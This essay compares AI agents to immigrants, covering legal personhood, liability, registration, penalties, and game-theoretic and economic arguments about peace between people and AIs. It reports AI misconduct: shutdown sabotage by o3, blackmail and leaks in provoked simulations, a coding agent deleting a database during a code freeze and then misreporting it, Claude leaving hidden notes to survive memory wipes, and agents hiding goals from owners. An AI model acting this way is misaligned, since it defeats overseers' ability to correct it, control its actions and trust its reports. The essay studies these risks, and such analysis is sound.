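Some sponsors have religious reasons, but the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, also has a practical one. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that a company whose self-driving car crashes should not be able to blame the software. The worry is reasonable, because a company could avoid paying damages by shifting liability to a legal person with no money. But denying that AI is a person does not settle which human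 pays. Ohio's bill addresses this by making owners or developers responsible, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that a blanket ban could discourage later legislators from working out who should pay when a highly independent agent causes harm.

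The bans may also let an agent run a company without being a person itself. They stop software from being a person, but companies remain persons, as in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) as first filed. Tennessee and Wyoming also recognise organisations that members govern through a "consensus algorithm". Delaware law blocks the simplest version of this by requiring a corporation's directors to be human. Ohio's bill would go further and bar AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive. Other recent bills would also keep AI out of corporate office, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*.

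### Duties, rights and registration

Legislators could place duties directly on agents without giving them rights, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They also want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Children are in a similar position, since in many countries a ten-year-old can be liable for breaking a window years before she can sign a binding lease.

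Parents can punish a ten-year-old, though, whereas a court has nothing to take from an agent with duties but no property. The agent's obedience would depend on its training, or on penalties for the people who trained it. If the training failed, the duty alone would give the agent no reason to comply.

The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, to own property, make contracts and sue, would protect agents but also let others sue them. An agent that broke a contract could pay damages from its own money. Su and Teo (2026) argue in *Can AI Agents have Rights?* that such rights need not depend on consciousness and could help check corporate power over AI. For that, retraining would also have to be limited, because a company that could freely change what its agents want could have them sign their property over to it.

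In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold AI agents legally accountable. Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a human or company, which would be liable for everything the agent did. This would give victims someone to sue, but it would sometimes make people pay for harm they could not have prevented. Alternatively, agents could be legal persons with their own money, which a court could seize. Either way, Hadfield and Koh expect that governments may want to license agents for particular kinds of work, as they license lawyers.

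Agents are starting to use the law and to help make it. *Superintelligence and Law* imagines a start-up's agents buying market data under a contract and suing the supplier when the data fails to arrive. AI can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's. Immigrants can usually use the courts for years before they can vote or hold office, whereas agents may write parts of the law before they have any standing under it. A legislature still has to pass what an agent drafts, but it may not read every clause carefully.

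### How many agents are there?

All these proposals assume that someone can tell which agent did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, February 2026) illustrates how hard this could be with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

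Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity an investigator might need. "Thin" identity connects each AI action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

They argue that thin identity is not enough, for the same reason it would be absurd to hold only Walmart liable if one of its employees went on a killing spree. The employee knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself, while Walmart usually can't know his plans. Likewise, an agent's owner may have chosen it carefully and still have no idea what it will do hundreds of steps into a task.

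They use twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the units have to follow goals. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will work. Copies of an agent could likewise be indifferent to one another or share goals.

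Some evidence about how models regard their copies comes from a 2025 test by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models count their copies' survival as partly their own. The effect may also have arisen because the dramatic wording made shutdown more prominent. In addition, o3 is now an old model.

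Rather than settle such questions, they propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Identifiable humans own it and AIs run it. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It works as follows:

1. The owner registers the A-corp publicly and gives a secret digital key to an AI manager.
2. The manager can issue limited keys to other AIs. One might be able to inspect a network but change nothing, and another to spend up to $100.
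3. Anyone dealing with an AI checks its key against the public register, which takes a fraction of a second.
4. The law treats whatever an AI does with a valid key as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't plead that a subordinate exceeded its instructions.
5. If the A-corp does harm, a court can take its assets. The owners lose at most their stake, unless the court lifts that limit, as it can when owners leave a company with too little money or use it for fraud.

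This provides thin identity directly, because the register identifies the owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, so a manager will share control only with AIs that have the same goals. An agent booking a flight to Istanbul would not give the main key to a copy booking one to Copenhagen. If managers choose badly, their A-corps will waste money and fail. Each surviving A-corp should therefore act like a single agent with steady goals, and a court can punish it without knowing how many AIs it contains.

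The solution is clever because markets would do the sorting that philosophers can't. But markets select for A-corps that keep their money, and those are the law-abiding ones only if law enforcement catches the others. Selection also takes time and many failures, some of which could be too harmful to learn from.

A more basic problem is that the A-corp's money belongs to its human owners. An AI will guard it only if it gets to use some for its own purposes. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all the assets out as dividends and close the company. They expect owners of successful A-corps to find it worthwhile to pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money as they like. Until owners do, the A-corp solves the easier problem of finding a human to sue much better than the harder one.

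Not everyone would join a registration system voluntarily. A pedestrian does not choose which self-driving car hits her, and a buyer of illegal goods would prefer not to know the seller's identity. Arbel and colleagues therefore want governments eventually to require registration for agents that act in public, and to require businesses to check that agents are registered.

### Barnett's case for freedom

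Barnett thinks that controlling agents without giving them rights makes them dishonest. An agent whose goals differ from its owner's has a strong reason to hide them if the owner would retrain it or shut it down for having them. Owners then watch more closely and agents get better at evasion, which he calls a "perpetual arms race of mistrust". An agent that could own property could pursue its goals openly. Barnett adds that freedom would do little harm if AIs turned out to share human goals, since they could give their income away. He would keep some controls, and he doesn't think an AI should get every right it asks for.

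Steven Byrnes replied that this is like ending burglary by handing burglars the money. Whatever the law forbids, some AIs will want to do it and will look for a way. They will look for ways to own property secretly if the law forbids them to own it, and for ways to evade tax if the law lets them own property but forbids tax evasion. Most humans would rebel against the first rule and accept the second, and Byrnes thinks that is the only reason it feels natural to expect the same of other agents.

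Barnett answered that people want different things too and mostly live in peace. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because their aims differ. Barnett thinks legislators can write the law so that the great majority of AIs do better by trading than by stealing. He excludes AIs that value theft for its own sake, but expects them to be rare.

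Byrnes then imagined an AI that would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people it was working with, and that would have a 40 percent chance of getting caught if it started one. Fearon's remedy, a bargain that leaves both sides better off, would here mean paying the AI not to start a pandemic. That is extortion, and the AI could repeat the demand five minutes later.

Byrnes is right that property rights don't remove the motive for crimes that remain profitable. But his comparison with burglars is a poor one, because an agent gains less by breaking the law when it can earn more lawfully. An agent that can buy paperclips has less reason to steal them. Rights also give it something to lose. Whether that is enough to deter it depends on what it could gain by crime, how likely it is to get caught and what would happen to it then.

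Barnett's argument also requires the rights to last. If a legislature could repeal them next year, an agent that had revealed its goals would be worse off than one that had hidden them. Immigrants face a milder form of this risk until they become citizens. The security that citizenship gives may be part of why it helped immigrants in Switzerland integrate.

### What a penalty does to an agent

A fine is the penalty that transfers most easily from people to agents. Suppose an agent owns *W* and could gain *G* by fraud. It gets caught with probability *p*, in which case a court takes everything it has. Fraud then pays on average when (1 − *p*)(*W* + *G*) > *W*, or equivalently when *p* < *G* / (*W* + *G*).

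| The agent owns | Fraud would gain it | Fraud pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50,000 | 98% |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
| $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 5% |

In Byrnes's example, the AI would gain as much from the crime as it already owns, so the crime is profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent. The chance in the example is 40 percent, so the AI commits the crime.

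Fines therefore work well on rich agents but hardly at all on poor ones. The same is true of people, but those with little money still fear prison. Governments could require each agent to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance before it may trade. They would also have to stop owners from setting up a new A-corp with almost no money for each risky venture. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding A-corps to discourage this, and they want courts to make the owners pay when it happens.

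Prison takes years from a person who has a limited number of them, separates her from her family and keeps her from committing further crimes in the meantime. Barnett expects that prison or deactivation would also deter his paperclip maximiser, because an AI that isn't running can't acquire paperclips. This is true of a lone agent in a hurry, but an agent with no deadline loses little from a pause, and if its copies share its goals, they can go on making paperclips while it is switched off. A court would have to stop all of them, as with the twins who care only that one of them succeeds. If they are copies of a popular model, stopping them would also interrupt the work of everyone who uses it, and a court would probably hesitate to do that over one fraud.

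Backups also complicate punishment, because an owner can restore an agent to its state on the day before the offence, leaving it with no memory of what it did. Punishing the restored agent might still deter others if agents care what happens to their later copies, but it would look much like punishing someone for a crime she has yet to commit. However, a developer can try to retrain an offending model so that it is no longer inclined to offend. Courts would then rely more on correction than on deterrence.

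Deportation hurts people because it separates them from their jobs, homes and relatives. But a company can run an agent from abroad and still sell its work in the country that expelled it, so a government would have to cut the agent off from banks and computing power instead. Arbel and colleagues think this would be effective. They compare a stolen copy of a model, without money to run it, to DNA in a test tube, and they expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers who can be sued. This would work only as long as the copy couldn't steal computing power or find a country willing to host it, and Harari warned that some countries might welcome AIs that others refuse to recognise.

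An agent could escape a bad reputation by changing its name, but a register would show that the name was new. If customers then offered new agents only small jobs, an agent that changed its name would lose the trust it had built, though honest newcomers would have to start with small jobs too. Records can also last too long. *An Economy of AI Agents* asks whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. It also asks whether agents should be able to sell their records, which would let a cheat buy a good name. The paper cites a model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can tamper with their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they last for a moderate time. This weakens the case that long-lived agents will behave better because they have more to lose in the future.

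### How agents behave under rules now

No one can yet measure how well legal penalties deter agents, because agents own nothing that a court could take. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This shows that a model can take a penalty into account when told about it, but not that it will consider the law without a reminder in the middle of a long task.

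In tests from 2025, agents broke rules even though nobody had asked them to. Arbel and colleagues cite work by David Byrd in which trading agents came up with pump-and-dump schemes (driving up the price of a share in order to sell it). They also cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues in which a model's goals conflicted with its employer's, and some leading models of the time attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information. Those simulations were designed to provoke such behavior, so they show what models could do under pressure but don't measure how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

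Agents have disobeyed in ordinary use too. Arbel and colleagues describe an incident from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It did this during a code freeze, an explicit instruction to change nothing, and then falsely claimed the data was unrecoverable. We can't tell from one incident how often agents break rules, because it leaves out the tasks that went well.

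A model may also try to avoid the effects of losing its memory. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a safety test in which Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. A court that ordered an owner to wipe an offending agent would therefore have to check what the agent had written elsewhere.

Some harm involves no disobedience. In experiments that *An Economy of AI Agents* reviews, independent pricing programs that met repeatedly learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There is also evidence from German petrol stations, which began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017. Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between rivals on prices, and these programs may never have made one. Forcing the programs to experiment more pushes prices back down, so prices may stay high because the programs try too few alternatives. If so, changing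 the software may work better than a fine.

Legislators have begun to write rules about AI agents that disobey, but the rules apply to the agents' makers. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the companies that build the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that a model will evade its developer's or user's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute such an evasion when one system runs as millions of instances or creates subordinate agents.

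## Mutual dependence

Immigrants have reasons to deal honestly besides fear of the courts. An immigrant who cheats her employer may lose her job, and an employer who cheats her may lose a worker. AI agents could have similar reasons as long as they and people need each other.

### What immigrants and their hosts exchange

Immigrants need wages and somewhere to live, and employers need workers, sometimes with skills that are scarce locally, such as nursing. Immigrants spend much of their pay on rent and in local shops, and they pay taxes on what they earn and buy. Rents may rise and some local workers face new competition, but enough people gain that expelling the immigrants would be expensive. AI agents take part in only some of these exchanges.

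| | Immigrants and their hosts | AI agents and people in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employers get workers, and immigrants get wages | Employers get the work, and the agent's owner gets any pay |
| Customers | Immigrants buy food, clothes and haircuts | Agents use computing power and data, which their owners pay for |
| Housing | Immigrants pay rent to local landlords | Agents run in data centres that people build, power and repair |
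| Skills | Each side does work that the other can't or won't do | Agents do much of the coding, and people do most of the physical work |
| Taxes | Immigrants pay tax on wages and spending | Agents pay none, though their owners pay tax on profits |

Dependence can protect people who cannot vote. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that governments could tax non-citizens and foreign companies until their property rights were worthless. Few do, because they would lose the gains from dealing with these people and companies.

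Mutual dependence does not always protect people, because an institution can profit from ruining those the country needs. A history of Portugal that Salib and Goldstein quote describes how the Inquisition pursued rich merchants from families of converted Jews and kept what it confiscated. Trade suffered and foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, but the king and nobles could do little about it.

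### The game without AI rights

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to work out whether trade could keep the peace between people and AIs. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and treats each as a single decision-maker. The AIs plan ahead and have goals that people don't share. They are moderately powerful, so they might win a fight with people but could not count on it. Their owners are free to delete or retrain them.

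Each player can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

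If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

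The order of the payoffs matters more than their size, and it depends on several assumptions. The winner takes resources that the loser would have used. Fighting destroys some of those resources, and the most when both sides attack. Striking is also better than defending. Attacks are all-or-nothing, because an opponent that survived could strike back. Salib and Goldstein add that a company gets the whole benefit of replacing a disobedient AI with a better one, while everybody shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. Companies will therefore shut AIs down more readily than is good for everyone else.

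Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to destroy them. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that AIs with this right would get 1,500 if they obeyed, while humans would get 3,500 by exploiting them. The AIs would rather have 1,500 than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone.

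But this arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Only humans would lose anything from the right, so the AIs would also have good reason to doubt it would last.

### How repeated trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein imagine a buyer and a seller who each get 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. Without an enforceable contract, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller could cheat too, so neither risks the deal. If a court will enforce the contract, cheating brings only 2, so both do better by honoring it.

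A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But they could trade repeatedly, for example by exchanging computing power for a vaccine. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, then 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But AIs might be able to replace their human trading partners easily, which the people in these studies could not do.

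Even in the model, trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it, because each side still does better to attack if it expects an attack. Suppose that trade is worth *V* to each side in the long run, and that one side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *p*. Trading is then the better choice when

*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

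If *V* is 5,001, a side has to be 99.9 percent sure of the other before it can safely trade. If *V* is 6,000, it has to be 50 percent sure, and if *V* is 14,000, only 10 percent. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than victory for a nervous side to trade safely. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people can still control AIs without such rights. Since people would be giving something up, AIs would have more reason to believe that people wanted peace.

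The model treats past earnings unrealistically. An attacker ends up with 5,000 in total however much it has already earned, so an AI that had made 10,000 from trade would lose half of it by attacking. A real attacker would keep its savings and take its victim's as well. Only the prospect of future trade would restrain it, and that may not be worth much. If each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, future trade is worth 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, on average, so the AI would do better to attack and gain 5,000.

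The same calculation applies to an impatient AI that values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before. Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just mean peace would require more trades, but at this rate no number of trades would be enough. So the model gives reason to expect peace only if trade with people is likely to stay valuable for a very long time.

### Would AIs go on wanting human labour?

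AIs might trade with people only to get the land, computers and power stations that people own, but once they had bought these, they would have no reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that AIs will go on wanting human labour. They accept that if human labour became worthless, giving AIs rights would no longer protect people, and AIs would do best to seize whatever people had left.

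They expect people to stay better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many think, because human hands are good at delicate work and data for training AIs in some skills may be hard to get. But they expect AIs to become more efficient at everything eventually. From then on, their argument depends on comparative advantage, which a party has in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would.

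Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but this would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is twice as fast.

Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so it won't be short of time, but it may be short of computer chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it will want to use all of them for mathematics and pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, people are a burden, since they need energy too and get less done with it. The AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. A very capable AI might end an energy shortage by inventing better power stations, but people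 would have to survive until then.

People who think this hope is naive often reply that we don't trade with ants. In response, Grace (2023) estimated what ants could earn. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. It could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5 a day. Ants could also clear pipes, find leaks and repair cracks that people can't reach. We could not get most of this work by force, because killing the ants would not get it done.

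Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. AIs can talk to us, so this obstacle would not apply. Even someone with no skills could agree to move out of an AI's way, which would save it the trouble of removing them. But what the AI would offer depends on how much trouble the person could cause by staying, which reflects their power more than their usefulness.

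Grace is right that the comparison with ants fails, but that doesn't show AIs would trade with us. She concedes that people may one day be less useful to AIs than ants could be to people. Horses are a better comparison. People could communicate with horses well enough to put millions of them to work, but still replaced most of them once engines did the work more cheaply.

### When anyone can run another copy

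Suppose that in an hour, an AI instance (one running copy) can make 100 designs or 20 repairs, and a person can make 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs.

Say they agree on a price of 2 designs per repair. In an hour, ten people make 20 repairs and the AI makes 100 designs. The AI pays 40 designs for the repairs and keeps 60. If it had made the repairs itself, it would have had no designs. Each person earns 4 designs instead of the 1 they could have made alone, so everybody gains.

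Now suppose anyone can run another instance for *k* dollars an hour. Each instance makes 20 repairs an hour, so nobody will pay more than *k*/20 dollars for a repair. A person who makes 2 repairs an hour can earn at most *k*/10 dollars an hour.

| Cost of an instance per hour (*k*) | Price of a repair | Person's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10 | $20 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $1 |
| $1 | $0.05 | $0.10 |

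At *k* = $10, trade continues. The person still does better at repairs, which earn her $1 an hour, than at designs, which would earn her 10 cents. That dollar buys 10 designs, so measured in designs, her wage is higher than before. But if food and rent cost $40 a day, she would have to work 40 hours a day to pay for them. A shortage of chips would raise both *k* and her wage, so Salib and Goldstein's argument works best when chips are scarce.

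The low wage also weakens the argument for peace. At $1 an hour, an employer pays the same for two repairs whether a person or another instance makes them, so the AI side would lose nothing if the person disappeared. The payoff per trade, which was supposed to outweigh the gains from an attack, falls from 3 to zero.

### Could people live on the wage?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gets a similar result for a whole economy. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every kind of work people do if it has enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live performance, is valuable but doesn't hold growth back.

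In this model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. Wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, as in the repair example. As computing power grows, workers' share of income falls towards zero.

The same model also implies that total wages never fall below their level before AGI if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. People could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so an economy that makes the best use of everyone must pay them at least that much in total. Individual workers could still lose a great deal. And the guarantee no longer holds if land or energy is scarce, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

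Scarcity of this kind is the basis of Barnett's argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from January 2025. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b*

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aAL*^(*a* − 1)*K*^*b*. Since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour increases. AIs that can do any job count as labour.

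For example, if *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, wages fall by 60 percent when AIs increase labour tenfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would offset that. The 21 percent fall comes from land and other resources that investment can't increase, which is why *a* and *b* add up to less than 1.

Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years because AIs would speed up invention and help build capital. He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology has physical limits. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he expects additional AIs to lower wages.

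Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the survivors became scarce enough to earn more. AIs that can replace people would remove that limit, because wages could fall to whatever it costs to run an AI. Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are personal judgments, not results of the formula. It is much more certain that comparative advantage lets both sides gain from trade but does not guarantee a minimum wage.

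People could still live well if they had other income. In *Life after work* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argued that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapsed, because people also earn investment income. They wrote this for Mechanize, which profits from automation. Their argument offers little to people who own nothing, and even investors would depend on AIs respecting the property of owners who do no useful work.

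### Work that machines can't or may not do

Machines may not take over every task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least and moves up. The economy needs all the tasks, so the ones machines can't yet do limit total output, and people who do them can earn high wages.

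There is always work for people, and wages may rise forever, if tasks have no maximum difficulty and enough of them are very hard. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh think a maximum is plausible because the human brain has finite computing power. They simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5, and in both cases wages collapsed as the economy neared it.

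Wages can also collapse while some work remains. If automation happens faster than investment in new capital, too many people compete for the remaining tasks. In one simulation, a burst of automation caused wages to collapse, but they recovered once investment caught up. The later recovery may be little comfort to a worker who loses her job early in the slump.

Societies could also reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep rising even after full automation became possible. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output.

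Nostalgic jobs, which people prefer other people to do, would do more to protect human incomes than to keep peace between humans and AIs. If people pay other people to be priests, they depend on each other, but the AIs don't depend on any of them. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might also prefer people for some work. This would make AIs depend on people to some extent, but nobody knows whether AIs will have this preference.

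What AIs would lose if people stopped working matters more for peace. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." In his model, AIs would lose nothing once the transition is over. Workers receive exactly what they add to output, so the owners of computing power earn the same with or without them.

### What AI systems need from people in 2026

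AIs still depend on people, who own the computers they run on, make the chips, build the power stations and repair what breaks. Most demand also comes from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and that about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Agents still need a human or a company to sign their contracts and hold their money.

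These needs give people considerable leverage, but some will last longer than others. Agents already do work that once needed a programmer, and Salib and Goldstein expect robots to overtake people at some physical tasks soon. Legal dependence lasts as long as legislators want it to and can enforce the law. Ownership of the computers could last longest, but it helps people only while owners can control what runs on them.

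Immigrants typically form more ties with their hosts over time. They learn the language, buy houses, start businesses that employ locals and send their children to local schools. AI agents, by contrast, may need people less each year. If so, the immigrant comparison will seem most accurate in the early years, when agents and people still trade a lot, but that will tell us little about later years.

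Salib and Goldstein suggest slowing this decline by law. AIs with rights could have a duty not to get better at tasks where people still have the advantage, and people could learn new skills that complement what AIs do. They concede that people would lose some of the benefits of trade under such a duty. It would also be hard to enforce against companies that profit from better AIs, and there is a limit to how quickly people can retrain.

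### When institutions no longer need people

Even if no AI ever attacks anyone, people could lose control of their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and cooperation to function. We seldom notice how much that need matters because it has been present in every society.

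A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need has encouraged governments to educate their people and grant them political rights. Even dictators need many people to go along with them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used AIs as officials and police would have much less to fear from a strike or a mass refusal to pay taxes.

In the economy, firms that insist on human oversight may lose business to firms that let AIs make decisions faster without it. People may also stop training for work that they expect AIs to take over, which makes AIs more likely to take it over. Culture could change in the same way. Ideas that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but an idea that spreads among AIs could survive however much it harmed people.

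Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters could try to protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend their money on lobbying and changing voters' minds. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its maker intends would not be enough, since the makers face the same pressures. They offer some proposals but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

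They describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have little influence over an economy that increasingly serves AIs, which is close to what Grace warned of. In the more severe one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live, as in Barnett's argument about wages.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it matters only if progress stops before AIs can do most work, and progress shows no sign of stopping so far. It is harder to say whether governments serve people because they need them. Governments support many disabled people who can't work, though most of these people have votes and working relatives.

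*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares a future government funded by AI with states that earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. Some oil states do give their people little say, but several Gulf monarchies spend generously on their citizens. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that voters can keep control of a government with a large income that doesn't come from their work. But the comparison is only partial, because most Norwegian adults still have jobs and the country depends on their work.

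## Comparable power

If AIs come to need people less, trade will do less to keep the peace, and relative power will matter more. An immigrant is about as strong as any native and faces a state that millions of natives support, so she has little to gain by defying it. Several philosophers have argued that law and property depend on a rough equality of power, which may not hold between people and AI agents.

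### Why law might need equals

Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are close enough in strength that even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Nobody can therefore rely on their own strength for safety, so Hobbes concluded that everyone has reason to accept a common ruler.

An AI agent might be safe from both methods. If it runs on many computers, it has no single body for a plotter to attack. Ganging up on it would work only if people were still the stronger side or other AIs joined them.

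A century later, David Hume imagined a species living among us that could reason but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that common humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing and would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Hume thought people already stood in this relation to animals. If AIs become strong enough, people will be in the position of the weaker species.

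Hume also wrote that Europeans imagined themselves as far above the Indians as people are above animals, and so dropped the restraints of both justice and humanity. A strong group may therefore abandon justice merely because it believes it is that superior, and it may not treat the weaker group with the gentleness Hume hoped for either.

His other example was women. Men together had the strength to keep women from owning anything, and in many nations they did, but he thought women could usually break up this alliance by winning over individual men. He was too optimistic, since English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property until the late nineteenth century. But an all-male Parliament then changed the law without women having to defeat anyone.

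In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed approximate equality as one of five plain facts that give people reason to have laws. Approximate equality means that no individual can dominate the others for long without help. This equality is also why punishment works, since the people willing to keep the law are normally stronger together than those who break it.

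Hart stressed that such facts could change. If people grew shells that nobody could pierce, the rule against killing would lose an obvious purpose. If some people became vastly stronger than the rest, the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get and live under the "protection" of the strong. Several strong men might sometimes fight each other, and accept rules only on matters that weren't worth a fight. People living among a few rival AIs could end up in much the same position, with each group depending on one of the AIs for protection.

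### Protecting people who cannot fight back

The obvious reply is that societies protect many people who could never fight for themselves. For example, a newborn or a man in a coma can own a house.

Philosophers disagree about whether self-interest could explain why people protect the vulnerable. Peter Vanderschraaf built a model in which helping vulnerable people becomes a convention. Robert Sugden objects in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that the convention does not benefit everyone who takes part, so in Hume's terms the help is a duty of humanity, not of justice. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts that such a model shows that protection is possible, but points out that nothing guarantees it. This second point matters more for a forecast about AIs, because many conventions are possible among strong parties, including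 ones that leave the weak out.

Some scholars think this debate misreads Hume. Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, argues that mutual advantage explains only how property and promising began, and denies that Hume's theory excludes disabled people or justifies taking the land of defenceless natives. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, also denies that Hume made justice depend on mutual advantage. This reading is more hopeful for people, because a rule that began among equals might still cover those who have since become weak, though something would have to keep the rule in force.

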